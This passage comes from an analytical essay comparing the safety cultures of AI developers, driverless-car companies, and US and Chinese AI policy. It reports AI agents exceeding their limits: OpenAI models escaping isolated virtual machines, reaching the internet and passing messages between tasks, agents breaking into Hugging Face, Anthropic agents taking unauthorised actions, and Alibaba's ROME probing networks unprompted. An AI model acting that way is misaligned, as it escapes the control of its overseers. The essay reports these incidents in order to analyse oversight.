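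At a staff meeting that month, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for collective action by laboratories and for government measures that change their incentives. This fits Dziuda's explanation of why firms in a race ask for regulation, though a company that only wanted its rivals to slow down would ask for the same thing.

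OpenAI's plans for safety cases bear on the argument that nobody can test an undefined system. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A training run is closer than a finished general-purpose model to the defined setting that Khlaaf and Myers West require, because the developer controls the computers it runs on and can specify what must not happen, such as a connection to the internet.

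Engineers can test such a specification. OpenAI reported in October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, that it had built an offline training environment and set its strongest models to attack it. The models found ways to escape from isolated virtual machines, reach the internet and pass messages between tasks that should have been separate. An AGI laboratory can therefore test at least containment the way engineers test ordinary products, although OpenAI did most of this work after its models had already got out.

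### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, two days after the second training pause ended, David Robinson announced in The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI because its culture was "broken". He had worked there for three and a half years and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), was responsible for the safety reports for 12 launches. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) adds that he led the drafting of the company's current safety framework.

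Robinson mainly criticised the policy of gradual release. Bot Mutiny quotes his argument that OpenAI's trial and error, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI had drawn the opposite lesson in July, when it wrote that its trouble with the long-task model had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. Both were describing the same approach, but OpenAI emphasised that it had caught and fixed the failures, while Robinson was thinking about a future failure that nobody could fix.

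Robinson wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it drew on the layered methods of aerospace and nuclear power, but Robinson wrote that he "never encountered a colleague who had experience making airplanes fly safely". These statements may both be true, since a company can borrow an idea from another industry without hiring anyone who has practised it.

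Robinson described colleagues as too busy "sprinting" between launches to consider big changes, a complaint about product deadlines much like Leike's. But he also complained about the pursuit of AGI, writing that such a company was no place to develop minds that might be smarter than people. He thought stronger incentives from outside the company were a large part of the solution.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The first claim is hard to reconcile with the break-ins of 2026. The pauses support the second, though most came after something had gone wrong. The cancelled Astra launch is the best evidence for the company, because a test led OpenAI to stop the model before its public release.

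### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google's executives had repeatedly refused to let researchers give the public access to it, at least partly because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Two of the researchers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left in 2021 and founded Character.AI, a chatbot company that was later sued over users' deaths. In 2024 Google rehired both men in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion.

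CNBC reported that in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's leaders were still defending their caution, telling staff that a wrong answer would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. This kind of risk to reputation is why products are said to encourage reliability. Billions of people used Google's search engine because they trusted it, so the company had a lot to lose from a chatbot that invented facts.

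Google became less cautious when it faced competition. The New York Times reported that managers declared a "code red" and planned to "recalibrate" the risk they would accept and speed up fairness reviews. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Bard made a mistake about a space telescope in its first advertisement, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion in a day. Bloomberg later reported that employees who tested Bard had urged the company not to launch it, and one had called it "a pathological liar". Google opened Bard to the public in March, describing it as an experiment.

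Of these histories, Google's most clearly supports the hypothesis that competition matters more than aims. Between November 2022 and March 2023, Google's business, chief executive and stated purpose stayed the same, while a rival's product became hugely popular. Google was still concerned about its reputation, but now it could also lose customers by waiting to release its own product.

Some of Google's earlier caution may have had little to do with safety. Google earns most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves fewer places to put them. Executives who wanted to protect that income would also have delayed releasing one. The accounts of events inside Google come largely from unnamed employees, who may have remembered their own warnings better than why those warnings were ignored.

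### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known pause commitment in September 2023, when it promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger until it had matching safeguards, even if this meant stopping while others continued. It removed that unilateral promise in February 2026, when it was one of the world's largest sellers of AI.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous. Some safeguards, such as protection against the best government hackers, might be beyond any single company. Testing had also turned out to be less exact than the company had hoped, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it did not make sense for the company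 to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic replaced the old promise with a pledge to publish safety plans and regular risk reports. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept a narrower commitment to delay if it was leading the race and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

Kaplan's reasoning matches several formal models of races, in which a firm that stops alone loses the prize and the danger remains. It also suits a company whose sales depend on having one of the best models. The change is roughly what Anthropic's founders might have predicted for a rival that sold products. But Anthropic's competitors had also become much stronger since 2023, so its history does not show whether rivalry or revenue mattered more.

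Within six months, Anthropic did stop some of its work. It had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed its safeguards, which led Axios to describe the usual roles of Anthropic and OpenAI as reversed. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks because its agents had taken unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had already resumed most of the work under new safeguards.

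Anthropic therefore paused without a binding promise to do so, which suggests that promises are a weak guide to conduct. According to Nolan, the company had also been moving product engineers to security work since April, about 150 in all. That is nearly 3% of its staff at the end of September. The transfers started before the July incidents, so the incidents cannot have been the original reason for them.

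Other AGI developers have retreated from similar promises. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". In April 2025, for example, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

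All four companies wanted to build AGI both when they made their promises and when they weakened them, so that aim alone explains neither decision. Microsoft, NVIDIA and G42 are not in the AGI group but had also set conditions for halting development. One test would be to check whether they kept those conditions, but the reviewers did not grade these three companies.

### xAI and a founder who feared AI

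Elon Musk had warned about AI for years before he founded xAI. In March 2023, he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and he announced xAI a few months later. If fear of AGI reliably led companies to work on safety, xAI should have done a lot of safety work.

The Future of Life Institute's panel found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. CNN reported in January 2026 that several people had left the company's already small safety team in the weeks before its image generator produced sexualised pictures of real people. A month later, a former employee told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI.

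Musk replied that safety was everyone's job at xAI, and that Tesla and SpaceX had no separate safety department either. This is a fair point, since headcounts miss safety work done in product teams. But Grok's results in tests of cheating, and the ease with which people used it to make abusive images, suggest that xAI did not work that way.

The founders of xAI and Anthropic both said they believed AI was dangerous, so that belief can't explain the difference between the companies. xAI started later and had to catch up, which may have encouraged it to take risks. Musk, who leads xAI, also has unusual views about which safeguards matter, and former employees said he saw many of them as censorship. Either reason could explain the difference, and it is hard to tell which matters more because no developer has both Musk's views and a comfortable lead.

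### Safe Superintelligence and the absence of products

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence, which makes it the closest of the companies in this section to a purely AGI-oriented developer. Its founders argued that this focus would make it safer, because the company would sell nothing until it built one and so short-term commercial pressures could not affect its safety work.

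The claim also includes the ambition to improve AI's abilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. Having no products removes the pressure to meet launch dates, but not to reach superintelligence before other laboratories. It may even strengthen that second pressure, because a company with no sales has no income if another laboratory gets there first.

Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in its first year, when it had around 20 employees. If it spent $500 million a year, the money would last six years. That protects it from pressure to serve customers, though its investors presumably expect a return.

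Outsiders can verify little about Safe Superintelligence beyond its funding and its lack of products. By the end of 2025, it had released no model and published no frontier safety framework or figures on safety spending. The Future of Life Institute, SaferAI and the transparency index do not rate it. It might be devoting most of its effort to alignment or hardly any. Its lack of products is supposed to protect its safety work, but it also hides that work from outsiders. When a company releases a model, customers and independent testers at least discover some of the model's faults.

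Sutskever has become less sure of the plan. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now gave more weight to releasing AI gradually, partly because people find it hard to imagine very powerful AI until they see it. This brought him closer to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. He had no product to sell, and so no obvious commercial reason to change his view, which makes the argument somewhat more credible than it was coming from OpenAI alone.

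### How far to trust people who leave

Much of what is known about these companies' cultures comes from people who resigned. They saw things that outsiders cannot, but they are a biased sample, because employees who think their company is careful enough usually stay and don't write about it publicly. If 20 safety researchers out of 500 resign in protest, the public may hear from all 20 and none of the other 480.

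People who leave can also have interests of their own. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of criticising OpenAI, and Sutskever started a competitor. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, but wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. 凤凰网 reports that some readers wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. Disclosure would be useful, but it would not settle whether the criticism is true. Someone who still holds shares loses money if the criticism lowers their price.

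Other pressures keep critics quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance there, refused to sign. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, responded that whether such a serious step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information. Current employees may fear losing their salaries, so their silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

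Jacob Coxon's testimony is unusual because he had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". Bot Mutiny notes the similarity to Robinson's criticism. Coxon condemned both companies despite their quite different reputations for safety, which suggests that something they share matters more than their cultural differences. It could be the aim of building AGI, but it could equally be their race with each other or their need for revenue. His comparison would be more informative if he had also worked for a supplier like Cohere.

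In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Salib, by contrast, had described OpenAI in 2024 as arguably the best place in the world for a researcher worried about AI risk, because it had the most advanced systems to study and was where someone could raise the alarm. Freedman's explanation of the August pause also implies that safety-minded employees have some power as long as the company fears losing them. If many of them follow Bengio's advice, AGI companies could end up with fewer safety staff even if their aims stay the same and no manager decides to cut safety work.

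## Interviews with AI workers and lessons from driverless cars

People who resign can describe only the companies they worked for, while researchers who study organisations compare many. Some of these researchers have spent decades studying why certain groups run dangerous technology with very few accidents. Their work can help test whether a company's aim shapes its safety culture.

### Organisations that rarely have accidents

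In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Partly in response, a group of researchers studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to find out how they avoided accidents. They called such groups high-reliability organisations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, summarises five habits that they found:

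- Staff look for failures. They study near misses, and take a long run without accidents as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- Managers distrust simple explanations, so they hire people with varied training and have them challenge each other.
- A small group always keeps track of what the whole system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising, because the next failure may be one that nobody has seen.
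- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, whatever their rank.

An organisation can have any of these habits, whatever its purpose. Junior employees can have the authority to stop work at a power plant or on an aircraft carrier, for example. It may matter more that neither organisation is usually hurrying to launch something new.

Outside pressure also helps. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies in industries like nuclear power have to show that their risks are acceptably low. American regulators require reactor designs to have an expected rate of core damage below once in 10,000 years, which would allow about one such accident a century in a country with 100 reactors. A plant's owner must meet this standard whether or not its managers care about safety.

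However, the researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and still had accidents.

### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) look at disasters and argue that people usually knew about the hazards beforehand, but that social, political and economic factors kept them from acting.

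Haste can lead organizations to neglect safety. During the Cold War, the US Navy cut safety-critical work from the overhaul of the submarine USS Scorpion to return it to service sooner, and later lost it in an accident. Soviet leaders demanded that nuclear plants be built faster, and the industry ignored design flaws. Kroll and colleagues see the same rush in talk of an "AI race" and in rapid cycles of new models and products. These examples support part of the case against AGI-oriented development, but the problem also affects product companies. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX, even though the company was closely regulated and sold to experienced customers.

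Studying disasters has the opposite bias to studying safe organisations. Many companies rush without ever having a famous accident, so finding that a company rushed before a disaster does not show how much rushing raised the risk.

Kroll and colleagues also warn managers not to treat culture like an operating system they can install. Culture affects what employees feel able to do, but employees still have to act. For example, a company might tell everyone to speak up and then argue over each warning until the launch date. Kroll and colleagues think the company has to agree beforehand that certain concerns will be decisive, and accept a short-term loss when someone raises one.

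Appointing an official critic may not help either. In experiments on teams, assigned devil's advocates had little effect when their teammates knew the dissent was only a procedure. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching in the cold. NASA and its contractor heard them and launched anyway. An AI company could likewise have a large safety team, and be rated well for it, without giving the team any power to delay a release.

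### What ethics staff say about product teams

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. Most were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, whose job was to get product teams to prevent harms such as racial bias. The companies had between about 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars.

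Most interviewees found their colleagues friendly and willing in principle, but product teams were rewarded for launches. Managers set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, and ethics staff met resistance when their advice threatened those dates. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a launch. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model, when changes were expensive. Interviewees had better experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage.

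Performance targets made this worse. Companies judged teams on numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and few ethics staff could express their results that way. One intern's job was to find evidence that a harmful feature would lose the company more money than restricting it would, but he never saw strong enough evidence. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

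These findings count against the idea that selling products makes a company careful, but they concern fairness, which is different from reliability. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product, because everyone could support that goal. Product teams may therefore have valued reliability more than ethics. Even so, a fault that customers would not notice was unlikely to delay a launch.

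*Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) reached similar conclusions from interviews with 26 people in the United States who were working on AI ethics at technology companies or had done so within the past three years. These workers had little power over products and depended on informal relationships. They could sometimes get changes made by arguing that the changes would improve the product or were needed to comply with regulations. The success of the compliance argument suggests that laws can give safety staff more influence within a company, in addition to punishing the company for violations.

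Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That figure does not show how often this happened, since an auditor would also have answered yes if clients had rejected only one recommendation in fifty.

The interview studies also have a selection problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated or unusually committed. Neither study compares product companies with AGI laboratories, so ethics staff at a laboratory might have the same complaints.

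### The community around AI safety

Safety staff who work on catastrophic risks often come from a different background. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the community that many of them belong to by analysing its online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold together a single community with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The community has its roots in longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

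An AGI laboratory's aim may attract such people, but the community has already taught them what to worry about, and its donors have paid for much of the research they read. A product company could therefore do more work on catastrophic risk by hiring them, without changing its aim.

A close community can also miss things. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed and colleagues' study to warn of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation. High-reliability organisations try to avoid such a monoculture by mixing different kinds of expertise. The paper proposes a code under which researchers would publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders could check their claims. The code would help more with published research than with safety work that a company keeps secret.

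### An engineer's account of OpenAI

In *Reflections on OpenAI*, the engineer Calvin French-Owen (2025) describes such unpublished work. He joined OpenAI in May 2024 and left about a year later, after helping to launch its coding agent, Codex. He thought safety was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading the company's critics, and that many people worked on it, though they published little.

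He saw the company give more attention to what he called practical risks than to theoretical ones. The practical risks included hate speech, abuse, political manipulation, self-harm, prompt injection and help with biological weapons. The theoretical ones included power-seeking AI and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Some people worked on the theoretical risks, but he did not think the company focused on them.

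This suggests that an AGI laboratory can spend much of its safety effort on problems in products already in use. But French-Owen's categories do not match the division between catastrophic-risk work and reliability, because he counts biological weapons as a practical risk. He also gave an impression rather than a count of staff hours. He worked on the product side, where he would have seen more of the people who deal with users.

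He says the Codex team went from the first lines of code to a public product in seven weeks, working most nights until 11 or midnight. OpenAI measured even this product by subscriptions to its expensive ChatGPT plan. He lists about eight engineers, four researchers, two designers, two people in sales and marketing, and a product manager on the team. He lists no safety specialist, although other teams may have reviewed the work. The schedule resembles the launch culture that Ali and colleagues' interviewees described at ordinary technology companies.

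French-Owen wrote that researchers at OpenAI largely chose their own projects, and that a problem people considered boring or already solved probably would not get attention. Kroll and colleagues report that high-reliability organisations value maintenance instead of mainly rewarding novelty. French-Owen's account is some evidence that a research mission draws effort away from reliability, but it comes from one person who spent a year at one company.

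French-Owen had also co-founded Segment, a company that sold only products, in its case software for handling customer data. In another 2025 essay, *Upsides and Downsides*, he argued that a young company's customers put up with faults to get something that nobody else offers, while later customers want security and software that keeps running. Segment put much more work into reliability after a bad few months and improved its security after some frightening incidents, but only years after it started. On this account, reliability depends on how demanding a company's customers have become, and a new product can sell well while its customers still tolerate faults.

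### Uber's fatal test drive

Driverless cars are a useful comparison because every company is building the same kind of product, and none needs AGI to sell it. If the aim of making a product were enough to make companies careful, these companies should have had similarly careful habits.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but according to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), it did not identify her as a pedestrian. Uber had also switched off the car's built-in Volvo automatic braking. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, had been streaming a television show on her phone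 throughout the trip.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and inadequate safeguards against their complacency, and it called all three ["a consequence of its inadequate safety culture"].

The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for insufficient oversight.

Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager who worked only on safety. It banned operators from using phones and could fire those who did, but it seldom checked the in-car video unless someone had reported a problem. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars.

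Uber also trained its operators to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and the operators told investigators that this happened routinely. Yet the part of the company that developed the software did not program the car to predict that a pedestrian outside a crosswalk might cross the road.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it had a separate safety department, two people in every car, cameras that detected inattention, and a rule that any employee could ask for testing to stop. It also lowered its cars' top speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. In Uber's simulation of the crash, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided hitting Herzberg. Uber put far more effort into safety after the crash, although its aim had not changed.

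### Cruise and the missing part of the story

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, was already running a driverless taxi service in San Francisco when it had its worst crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

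Cruise's handling of the crash damaged the company more than the crash itself did. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging at their first meeting, while Cruise said it had played the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had relied on the video to show the dragging and had not pointed it out, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the video properly. The firm did not find that employees had intended to deceive regulators, but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials.

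California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. The two penalties were about 0.02% of that sum, so losing the permits and public trust was a much stronger punishment.

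### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, publishes the most detailed safety record of the three. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
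|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It takes data on its own crashes from federally required reports and data on human drivers' crashes from police records, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo also raises the human injury crash rate to account for them. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without the adjustment.

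Waymo's advantage also varies by city. It had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, mostly because the estimated human rate is much higher in San Francisco. The comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

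Waymo chose how to present these figures, but it publishes the underlying data, and its researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The figures are good evidence about the reliability of its cars but weaker evidence about safety effort, because a company could have few crashes thanks to better sensors or more money. Waymo says it also prepares a safety case before releasing a system, and uses the crash figures only to check afterwards whether that process worked.

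### Regulators, visible injuries and lawsuits

Uber tested its self-driving cars in Arizona, which had no specific safety requirements for such cars when a person was inside. Federal regulators invited companies to submit a safety assessment, but this was voluntary. In a letter after its investigation, the NTSB listed the need for risk-management requirements for testing on public roads as one of two safety issues, alongside Uber's culture. California, by contrast, required permits, so it could withdraw Cruise's.

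Regulation does not explain every difference. Cruise and Waymo both operated in San Francisco under the same state and federal rules, and both had wealthy parent companies. Their leaders' attitudes to disclosure plausibly explain what happened to Cruise, but luck also played a part, since the events began with another driver's collision.

Both crashes caused visible injuries, and police, cameras and a known victim made it hard for Uber or Cruise to treat the event as a minor fault. Neither victim was a customer, and Uber was not carrying passengers in its self-driving cars at the time, so customers could not have pushed it to be more careful by switching to another company.

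Lawsuits are harder to assess. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after her death, according to FreightWaves' *Uber’s “inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal crash*, so no court decided how much the company owed. Prosecutors charged the operator, not Uber. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails. If companies can pass on blame this way, the threat of legal action gives them less reason to fix the system.

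### How far this applies to general-purpose AI

Driverless car companies with the same product aim had very different safety practices, and one company changed its practices greatly without changing its aim. The same should hold for companies selling general-purpose AI, because a sales target is no more likely to lead to a safety department at a company that sells language models than at one that makes driverless cars. But none of the car companies compared was pursuing AGI through its cars, so the comparison can't show whether that aim would have made safety better or worse.

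The forces that made car companies more careful are also weaker for general-purpose AI. A regulator can allow driverless cars in one city at a time, but a developer can release a language model worldwide in a day. Crashes happen at a known time and place, while someone who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice may never discover the mistake. Chatbots also have no agreed equivalent of miles driven. The comparison works best for narrow AI products, such as an assistant that handles refunds, because the owner can count both requests and errors.

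Learning from accidents works worst for catastrophic risks. Uber corrected its software after one death, but a developer may not get the chance to correct a system that has caused a catastrophe. Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that regulators might require the risk of AI escaping human control to be below 1 in 100,000. If that limit applied to each year, a developer relying only on a clean record would need about 300,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident of meeting it. Wasil and colleagues therefore propose that developers submit other evidence, including tests of the model's behaviour, studies of its internal workings and proof of a good safety culture. Safety culture is the hardest of these to verify, since Uber had a written list of values before the crash.

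## The United States and China compared

Uber and Cruise made the same kind of product under different state regulators. Developers in the United States and China also differ in their chip supply, how they release models and the language they publish in, so the effect of their aims is harder to isolate. Contrasting the two countries' aims is still popular. The full headline of The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* adds "but U.S. companies are". If the headline is right and product aims encourage reliability, Chinese developers should make more dependable systems than American developers do. They should also do less work on catastrophic risk if fear of catastrophe accompanies AGI aims.

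### Application as national policy

The Chinese government's stated priority is to use AI throughout the economy. In April 2025, Xi Jinping led a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, and state television summarized its message as self-reliance and an "application-oriented approach". *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) describes this as part of a consistent policy, and cites a report that most delegates at the 2024 meeting of China's legislature thought AGI was a distant goal, detached from the country's economic reality. The "AI+" plan, which followed later in 2025, promotes AI in manufacturing, science, education and health care. Official targets would put AI in 70% of key sectors by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *China, the United States, and the AI Race* (Froman).

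Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), thinks Americans have always viewed AI in terms of AGI, so they ask whether every accident and every solved mathematical problem means AGI is close. He thinks China's leaders look at the same events without AGI in mind.

Chinese companies' products fit this policy. Brookings describes their work on storing a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the model needs, and their strategy of giving models away and charging for related services. Chinese firms also sell phones that can order food or book tickets by operating other apps, and run robotaxis and delivery drones. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* counts 2,027,200 factory robots at work in China in 2024, more than five times as many as in the United States.

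Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, notes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. He argues that China's path has advantages in "stability and controllability", while the American path risks instability because it concentrates computing power and data on one technical approach. His essay describes both countries' policies in some detail but gives no error rates, accident figures or measures of safety work.

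In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, 钟 (2026) wrote more bluntly that the market-led American approach pays less attention to safety. As an example of the result, 钟 cited OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. One incident cannot establish this claim, and a Chinese agent, Alibaba's ROME, had also probed its owner's networks without instructions.

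### Chinese companies that want AGI

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors for 3 hours and 44 minutes. 李 and 温 obtained a record of the meeting for the newspaper National Business Daily, and an institution that had invested in DeepSeek told them it was genuine (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed the record (EconoTimes, *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*, 2026).

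According to this record, DeepSeek works only on the "main line" to AGI, and its consumer and business products are by-products. Liang said the company at one time did not want to keep serving consumers, but they would not leave. In selected remarks published in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), he adds that DeepSeek builds models first to be useful to its own developers, because that is the fastest way to AGI. A few people can maintain the service it sells to programmers, with no sales staff or customer support.

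DeepSeek therefore fits the AGI-oriented type better than OpenAI or Anthropic, which both depend on large sales. Other Chinese companies are mixed. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. At the time, Alibaba was also building its models into consumer services. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that he thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

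The term AGI may also make the two countries' companies sound more different than they are. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, spoke to Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that they define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Their definition is close to the one in OpenAI's Charter.

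A company interested in robots may also be interested in AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level intelligence to develop through interaction with the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software improving itself. Liang places robotics at the end of his route to AGI, after models that keep learning and can develop their successors.

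It is also unclear whether China leads in AI use. CSIS cites a 2024 survey in which 83% of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. A McKinsey survey the next year found almost no difference between Greater China and North America. Microsoft later estimated that 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States. A government can promote AI use because it thinks too few people use it, so promotion is not evidence of a lead.

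### What Chinese law requires

China has regulated AI in stages since 2022, and *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes its system of assessments, official filings, technical standards and government oversight. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, mainly cover what a system produces. A supporting 2024 technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, calls for a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer.

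This is content control, which overlaps only partly with safety as people usually mean it. Filters that stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb and filters that stop it from criticising the Communist Party both help a company pass the test. Chinese companies look very diligent if all of this work counts as safety effort, but much less so if only the first kind of filter counts.

China's 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company has not offered to the public. Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during training or testing, so the same rules in the United States would not have covered them.

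China's rules on agents, issued in May 2026, are closer to product reliability requirements. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), they require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and they give users the final decision on what an agent does. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. However, *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 report that describes enforcement in China as "selective and uneven", with regulators acting in campaigns that follow orders from the state or the party.

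The US federal government relies more on promises from companies. In September 2026 the White House announced a safety commitment by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others, which ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes as voluntary. But California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish plans for preventing catastrophes, while China has so far issued mostly guidance on the subject. China's binding rules are concentrated in areas where American rules are weakest.

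### Official warnings about losing control

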